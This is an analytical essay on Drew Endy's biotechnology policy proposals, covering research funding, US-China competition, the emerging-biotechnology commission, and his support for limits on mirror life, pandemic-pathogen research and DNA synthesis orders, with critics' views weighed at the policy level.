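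Several of his recommendations follow from this. The proposed Bio-Measurement Laboratory at NIST would set standards for measuring biology, so that laboratories and factories could compare their results. NIST has separate laboratories for physics and chemistry, but biology has only two divisions within the chemistry laboratory. The Energy Department would fund National Biotechnology Accelerators to improve the everyday work of measuring, modelling and making things with biology, and entrepreneurs could use the resulting tools free of charge. The department would also fund "large language laboratories" to develop the world's leading AI models for biology. In an article for the Hoover Institution, Endy and Audrey Jung, a Stanford undergraduate, proposed that these laboratories also secure such models.

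He also asked for a tenfold increase in the National Science Foundation's support for foundational biology and biotechnology. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that the country needs to spend "only a few billion dollars per year" to stay ahead. If the foundation now spends $500 million a year on such work, the increase alone would cost $4.5 billion. Four months later he asked the House committee only to reorient the foundation towards basic research, and in July 2026 he proposed moving about 10% of application-focused funding to science, tools and better methods. The 2026 proposal is easier to afford, but it would still take money from work that patients want now. Endy concedes that the pressure to cure diseases is justified, and that Congress would have to pay for research whose benefits arrive after the next election.

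Another problem with free tools is that China can use them too. Endy told senators that Beijing was already "reading and running with" American playbooks, and the 2012 roadmap is a good example. The United States would gain more from open research if it also had the factories to use it.

Endy expects most of the cost to come from those factories. A pilot plant shows that a process works outside the laboratory, while a full-scale plant makes enough to sell. He estimates that each dollar spent on the pilot stage will require, on average, another twenty at full scale. If a government put $500 million into pilot plants, companies would then need to find $10 billion. He gives no source or calculation for the ratio and doesn't say whether it allows for pilots that fail, so it is best read as an experienced engineer's rule of thumb. It does explain why he objects to federal programmes that pay mainly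 for pilots. Endy and Jung want tax-free "bio-bonds" to help fill the gap, since officials would not have to choose which companies to support.

The reward Endy describes is a global bioeconomy of about $30 trillion a year. In his 2025 testimonies, he said it could reach that size by mid-century, and in 2026 he cited a challenge to get there within twenty years, with the American share reaching $10 trillion. Reaching $30 trillion in twenty years would take global growth of about 11% a year. In their article, Endy and Jung say it will happen by 2030, which would take about 50% a year and is not credible.

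### The commission on emerging biotechnology

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress created in 2021, published its main report in April 2025. The commission called for at least $15 billion over five years and a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the White House, and gave the country three years to act, according to PharmaVoice. Two months later Endy endorsed the coordination office and the commission's proposal for grand research challenges. He presented his accelerators and AI laboratories as additions to the research centres the commission wanted.

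The commission's strategy, in words quoted by BioCentury, was to "make America innovate faster, and slow China down". Endy's recommendations in that testimony concern only the first goal.

Congress has been most receptive on defence. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that many of the commission's recommendations were in that year's House and Senate defence bills, including a Senate proposal for a biotechnology office at the Pentagon. A Senate committee added more in June 2026, according to NSCEB's *Senate Committee Again Advances Biotech Priorities for Defense* (2026).

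The coordination office has made slower progress. In April 2025 senators introduced the bill to create it, and they held a hearing in March 2026, but The Lobby's *National Biotechnology Initiative Act of 2025* shows no vote in either chamber. House members have since submitted the bill as an amendment to the next defence bill, according to NSCEB's *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process*. *Why a US senator wants a biotech leader in the White House* (Maddox, 2026) reports that the commission's chairman, Senator Todd Young, was still asking in September 2026 for a biotechnology leader in the White House with access to the president. The commission's authority expires on 31 December 2026, according to its September newsletter (NSCEB, 2026).

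### Distrust, interdependence and cooperation with Beijing

Talk of a race can make cooperation harder. The commission's language is particularly hostile. *NSCEB Assesses Future of U.S.-China Biotechnology Competition* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025) reports that a December 2025 commission paper attributed China's position partly to "brute force economics". Endy is warmer, crediting Chinese scientists and students with hard work and ambition. He told the House committee that many people in the field in China see it as an area for collaboration. But he still speaks of winning, and officials who accept his account of the competition can draw harsher conclusions than he does.

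Relations have worsened. In October 2026 the Trump administration barred imports from BGI and two affiliates, alleging links to forced labour in Xinjiang, which BGI denied. Tang (2026) reports in *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations* that China's government called the ban "political manipulation" and promised to protect its interests. Since the stated reason was forced labour, it would be unfair to blame the ban on talk of a race, but the dispute shows how little goodwill there is for the cooperation Endy wants.

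Interdependence also has benefits that are easy to overlook when competition is described as a race. Groenewegen-Lau (2025), in *How China's Biotech Is Changing Global Ecosystems*, described a record $41.5 billion in licensing deals as a good match for both sides. Western companies need new drugs because patents worth $250 billion will soon expire, and Chinese companies need foreign currency and partners for late-stage development. Patients gain if the drugs work, and both sides have a reason to keep working together.

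The security risk varies with the kind of trade. If relations break down, a company that has licensed a drug and knows how to make it can often move production elsewhere, but a hospital that needs antibiotics every week cannot wait for a new factory. This is a strong argument for second suppliers and reserve stocks of essential ingredients, but a much weaker one for cutting Chinese companies out of drug research.

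Endy told the commission that cooperation would matter most on biological weapons. No country admits to having an offensive programme, but he warned that distrust between governments, including Washington and Beijing, could grow. He wanted the two governments to find "common ground and creative approaches" in strengthening opposition to such weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspection system, and Endy did not propose one or any other specific reform. His most practical proposal is for an open national biodefence institute that would work with international partners.

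Endy also asked whether the United States should adopt "a more cooperative 'second place' stance" if it could not, or would not, lead while China did. He expected that China would gain considerable leverage, because American access to hardy seeds, essential medicines, new materials and even military power would increasingly depend on Beijing. He did not discuss what the United States might gain from cooperating, or how far reserve stocks and allied suppliers could reduce that leverage. Most countries already rely on others for much of their biotechnology. Endy worries about relying on Beijing in particular, so his case for first place depends on how far the United States can trust the Chinese government, as well as on how biotechnology develops.

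## Where Endy wants limits: mirror life, dangerous pathogens and DNA orders

Endy wants to speed up most of biotechnology, but in December 2024 he joined 37 other scientists in urging that nobody create mirror life. He and his Hoover co-authors also want governments to forbid most research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. They are far more permissive about made-to-order DNA because they fear that strict rules would send customers to foreign suppliers.

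### The warning about mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. Mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical, would use the opposite forms throughout. On their own they would work just as ordinary bacteria do, but other organisms would have trouble dealing with them.

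Much of the immune system relies on receptors that fit parts of an invader as a glove fits a hand, and a left glove fits a right hand poorly. Adamala, Agashe, Endy and colleagues concluded in their *Science* paper, *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, that mirror bacteria would probably escape many of the defences of people, animals and plants. Bacteria regularly enter through small breaks in the skin and gut, and a healthy body clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many predators might be unable to eat them. Mirror bacteria could still find food, because some nutrients have no handedness.

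Some of these claims are firmer than others. In Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025), Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate and co-author, calls the resistance to viruses "100 percent sure". The prediction about immunity rests partly on experiments with mirror proteins, which do not reliably trigger antibodies. Nobody has tested a whole mirror bacterium, because none exists. Szostak and his co-authors admit that their analysis is uncertain, but they still want a halt because they could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, and nobody could remove a mirror organism from the wild once it had spread.

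They recommend that governments ban research to create mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to pay for it. They also want to stop anyone from producing a complete set of mirror genes or proteins, and suggest monitoring purchases of the ingredients for mirror DNA. Built-in safeguards would not change their view, because these can fail and someone could later remove them. They would allow most research on building cells of normal handedness, as well as work on individual mirror molecules, which break down slowly in the body and could make long-lasting drugs. They think a ban would sacrifice little because, although mirror bacteria might help manufacture mirror molecules, chemists can already make these in other ways.

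### Endy's own reasons

Stanford University interviewed Endy and a co-author, the immunologist Mark Davis, when the paper appeared. Davis said, "Let's not go there." Endy thought a serious attempt would cost about $500 million, and that scientists should speak up ten years ahead, before "a single group or country takes a unilateral run at it".

He explained the estimate in Science Friday's *Biologists Call For A Halt To 'Mirror Life' Research* (2025). Endy sees a mirror cell as a construction project, so he would rather ask how much money it needs than how many years. Artificial intelligence companies had shown that people can raise such sums. He guessed that the work would take at least 1,000 people 1,000 days. Spread over that much work, his estimate allows $500 per person per day, which would cover salaries and little else, so the true cost is probably higher. His guess also suggests that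 a well-funded group could finish in about three years, leaving governments little time to react.

The ecological argument persuaded him most. Companies could develop new antibiotics for people, he said, but nobody would treat the chipmunks. His usual strategy of vaccines, tests and medicines fails here because these protect only those who can get them. Adamala and colleagues likewise thought that mirror antibiotics and resistant crops could prevent only a fraction of the harm.

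Endy also worried that the warning would add to public fear of biotechnology. He wanted to discuss the extreme cases openly because he sees "no future for bioengineering that doesn't include the routine building of entire cells". But better methods for building ordinary cells, the work he most wants to advance, would also make it easier to build the mirror cells he wants to prevent.

### What the critics dispute

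Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts that mirror bacteria would survive well. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, he says they would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and compares the warning to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime thirty years later. He told Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, that the danger ranks about 382nd on his list of threats to humanity.

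The transistor comparison is unfair to the proposal, which would not restrict useful mirror molecules. Ellington's fear that regulators will go further than the scientists asked is harder to dismiss. Only evidence can settle whether mirror bacteria could survive. Adamala and colleagues accept that the bacteria would be worse at finding some kinds of food, but think that freedom from predators could make up for it.

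David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, challenges the immune argument in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026). He points to animal studies in which short chains of mirror amino acids provoked strong immune responses. He also says that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness and that chemists could make mirror versions of others. These drugs could help patients, but they wouldn't protect wild animals. Researchers can test the immune claim without building a mirror bacterium, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is offering grants for this work.

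Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror molecules, objects to treating them as a step towards mirror organisms. Zhu (2025) argued in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* that scientists did not yet know how to assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. That gap has since narrowed. In July, Zimmer and Hernandez (2026) reported that Kate Adamala's laboratory had made simple cells that compete with one another for food. Adamala, a co-author of the warning, hesitates to call them alive. Anyone building a mirror version would still have to make every component in its mirror-image form.

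The practical disagreement is mostly about the ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins. Zhu wants to develop a mirror ribosome because it might produce medicines more efficiently than chemists can. Adamala would stop there because she thinks the steps from a mirror ribosome to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. At a September 2025 workshop, which the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises, Ellington himself suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. Other participants said that there was little evidence for judging the threat and that individual mirror molecules carried few risks.

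By late 2026 the warning had influenced funders and advisers more than lawmakers. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has said it will not fund research leading to a mirror microbe, according to Ornes, and in March the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that the ability to make one was growing. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was disappointed that no immediate moratorium had followed, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. No group was known to be trying to build a mirror organism, according to BBC Science Focus. In November, Glickstein (2026) estimated in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to build one in ten to thirty years. George Church, another of Endy's co-authors, thinks someone could already start, according to Noema's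 *The Doomsday Organism*.

### A default of no for pandemic pathogens

The Hoover Institution authors propose that governments forbid all research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic unless reviewers approve a specific project. Reviewers would approve only live-pathogen work that is absolutely necessary for better tests, treatments or vaccines. The list of restricted pathogens would start with smallpox, influenza, Nipah virus, and coronaviruses that infect people or are close to doing so.

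The plan is modeled on the controls for smallpox. An international panel, independent of the researchers, would review each research proposal. A few laboratories would do the work under international inspection and share the results with everyone. Other laboratories would give up their stocks, as laboratories did with smallpox after the World Health Organization traced every one that held it in the 1970s. Anyone who kept a forbidden pathogen would face penalties like those for smallpox. In the United States, those are fines of up to $2 million and prison terms of 25 years to life. All of this is due by mid-2028.

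Accidents are the best argument for such a rule. The last person to die of smallpox, in 1978, was Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked one floor above a laboratory studying the virus. WHO inspectors had already told the laboratory that its conditions were unsafe, and its staff were rushing to finish their work before it closed. Fewer laboratories would mean fewer chances for such accidents and fewer places for investigators to check after an outbreak. The smallpox system has also allowed useful research, including the development of tecovirimat, the first smallpox treatment approved in the US.

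Influenza would be much harder to control in this way. Unlike smallpox, it still circulates, returning every winter, and hospitals and vaccine makers routinely handle live virus. The list would have to name particular strains or kinds of experiment, and people already disagree about those. "Gain of function" can mean making a virus more dangerous, but officials also apply the term to routine work such as growing viruses for vaccines. The US government halted funding for risky experiments in 2014, restarted it in 2017 and paused it again in 2025.

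The rule could also slow the response to a new disease. The Swiss scientists who rebuilt the COVID virus in February 2020 were trying to fight the pandemic, and under a default-no rule they would have needed permission first. The proposal sets no time limit for the review. The scientists also worked from a published sequence, which shows that destroying stocks of a pathogen cannot remove it for good. The rule would therefore do more to prevent accidents at law-abiding laboratories than to stop a determined attacker.

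### Bioaudits

The Hoover Institution authors propose bioaudits to check what laboratories do in practice. Independent professionals, bound by confidentiality agreements, would inspect universities, companies and government facilities for gaps in safety and security. Bioauditors would need a qualification like an accountant's, and a federal board would set their standards and punish firms that falsified reports.

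The proposal's best example also shows the weakness of audits. The US accounting regulator fined Deloitte China $20 million for letting clients do some of their own audit work, but it caught the offence only afterwards. That is better protection against fraud than against an escaped virus. Auditors also can't inspect a laboratory that nobody knows about. Bioaudits should start by mid-2028, but certification and federal oversight could come as late as 2030, so the first auditors might work for two years without either. The proposal also doesn't specify which laboratories would have to take part.

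### DNA orders

The US government recommended DNA synthesis screening in 2010 and, as Hopkins recounts, has since moved beyond a purely voluntary approach. The Hoover Institution authors do not oppose screening but write that full coverage "may be unrealistic or counterproductive".

"Security starts with competitiveness," they argue, because researchers who find American suppliers slow or restrictive will buy elsewhere. Suppose American companies sell half the world's synthetic DNA and screen 90% of their orders, while foreign companies screen none. Then 45% of the world's orders are screened. If a stricter rule made the American companies screen every order but cut their market share to 30%, only 30% of the world's orders would be screened.

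The result depends on how many orders foreign companies screen. If they screened more than 75%, the stricter rule would raise total coverage even after American companies had lost those customers. The paper gives no evidence that screening drives away so many buyers. Endy's laboratory went to Genscript for difficult genes because it was reliable, which suggests that quality matters to buyers at least as much as screening does. Total coverage is also an imperfect measure of safety, since an attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen.

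Governments could address much of the problem by regulating buyers. If the US government required everyone with a federal research grant to use suppliers that screen orders, those researchers would gain nothing by ordering from a lax company abroad. Other governments could adopt matching rules. Endy's 2003 proposal for registries of biological parts also relied on pressure from customers. Better American DNA companies would still help, because countries agree more easily on standards that their best suppliers already meet.

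The authors object that screening puts the burden on DNA companies, many of them start-ups, and could one day let a central authority censor what people build. They would prefer a system that customers run themselves, using zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A laboratory could prove that it had ordered nothing on a list of dangerous sequences while keeping its designs private.

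This could work well for bioaudits, because an auditor could check a laboratory's record without seeing its trade secrets. It offers less privacy from the supplier, which must know a sequence to make it. The proof would also be only as good as the list. Tucholski (2026) argues that advances in DNA synthesis undermine oversight based on particular sequences and organisms, and user-run screening would not solve that problem. The authors compare screening to airport security, which misses some threats and works only alongside other defences.

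### Whether one principle explains all three

Endy does not state a common principle for these limits in the Hoover report or in his testimony. One possible reading is that he would forbid work when defence looks infeasible, the benefits are small and few people can yet do it. Mirror bacteria meet all three conditions. Laboratories everywhere depend on DNA synthesis, many companies sell it, and defences against most of its misuse are at least possible, so it meets none of them.

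Pandemic pathogens don't fit this argument well, because vaccines and clean air can help against them, research on them has produced a useful drug, and the Hoover Institution authors write that many people could build a pandemic-level threat. The strict limits they want make more sense as a way to prevent accidents. Endy's claim that nobody can control access to biotechnology is about people who would ignore the rules, whereas most laboratories that might have an accident would obey them.

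His positions make more sense if he judges a rule by how much useful work it would stop. A ban on mirror bacteria would stop almost no current work. The default-no rule would end some research in a limited field, while heavy restrictions on DNA orders would affect nearly every biology laboratory. On this reading, restraint and capacity are compatible as long as the forbidden work is easy to separate from the rest. Sebastian Oehm, a co-author of the mirror-life paper, told BBC Science Focus that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are the reverse. The two will become harder to separate as scientists get better at building cells.

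In his February 2025 testimony, Endy cited as evidence of China's strength in research the first mirror-image RNA polymerase (an enzyme that makes RNA) and components of a mirror ribosome, "as needed to make mirror-life". He also called research towards mirror life a safety and security concern. Both can be true, since difficult work can show skill and also bring a danger closer. But two months earlier he had signed a paper that recommended no new restrictions on most mirror molecules. In the testimony he described such molecules by the organism they might lead to, which is what Zhu objects to. He did not tell the commission whether the United States should try to match this research or encourage both countries to stop short of a mirror ribosome.

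The Hoover Institution authors add to the confusion by listing mirror bacteria among the new risks a country would face if it fell behind in biotechnology. None of their recommendations deals with mirror bacteria, and Endy himself says better biotechnology could not protect the natural world from them. American leadership might help scientists spot a dangerous project, but prevention depends on every capable country holding back. Three of the warning's 38 authors work at Chinese institutions, and China, Germany and the United States have all funded mirror biology. A ban would need support from all three governments, so the United States has more to gain here from China's cooperation than from staying ahead of it.
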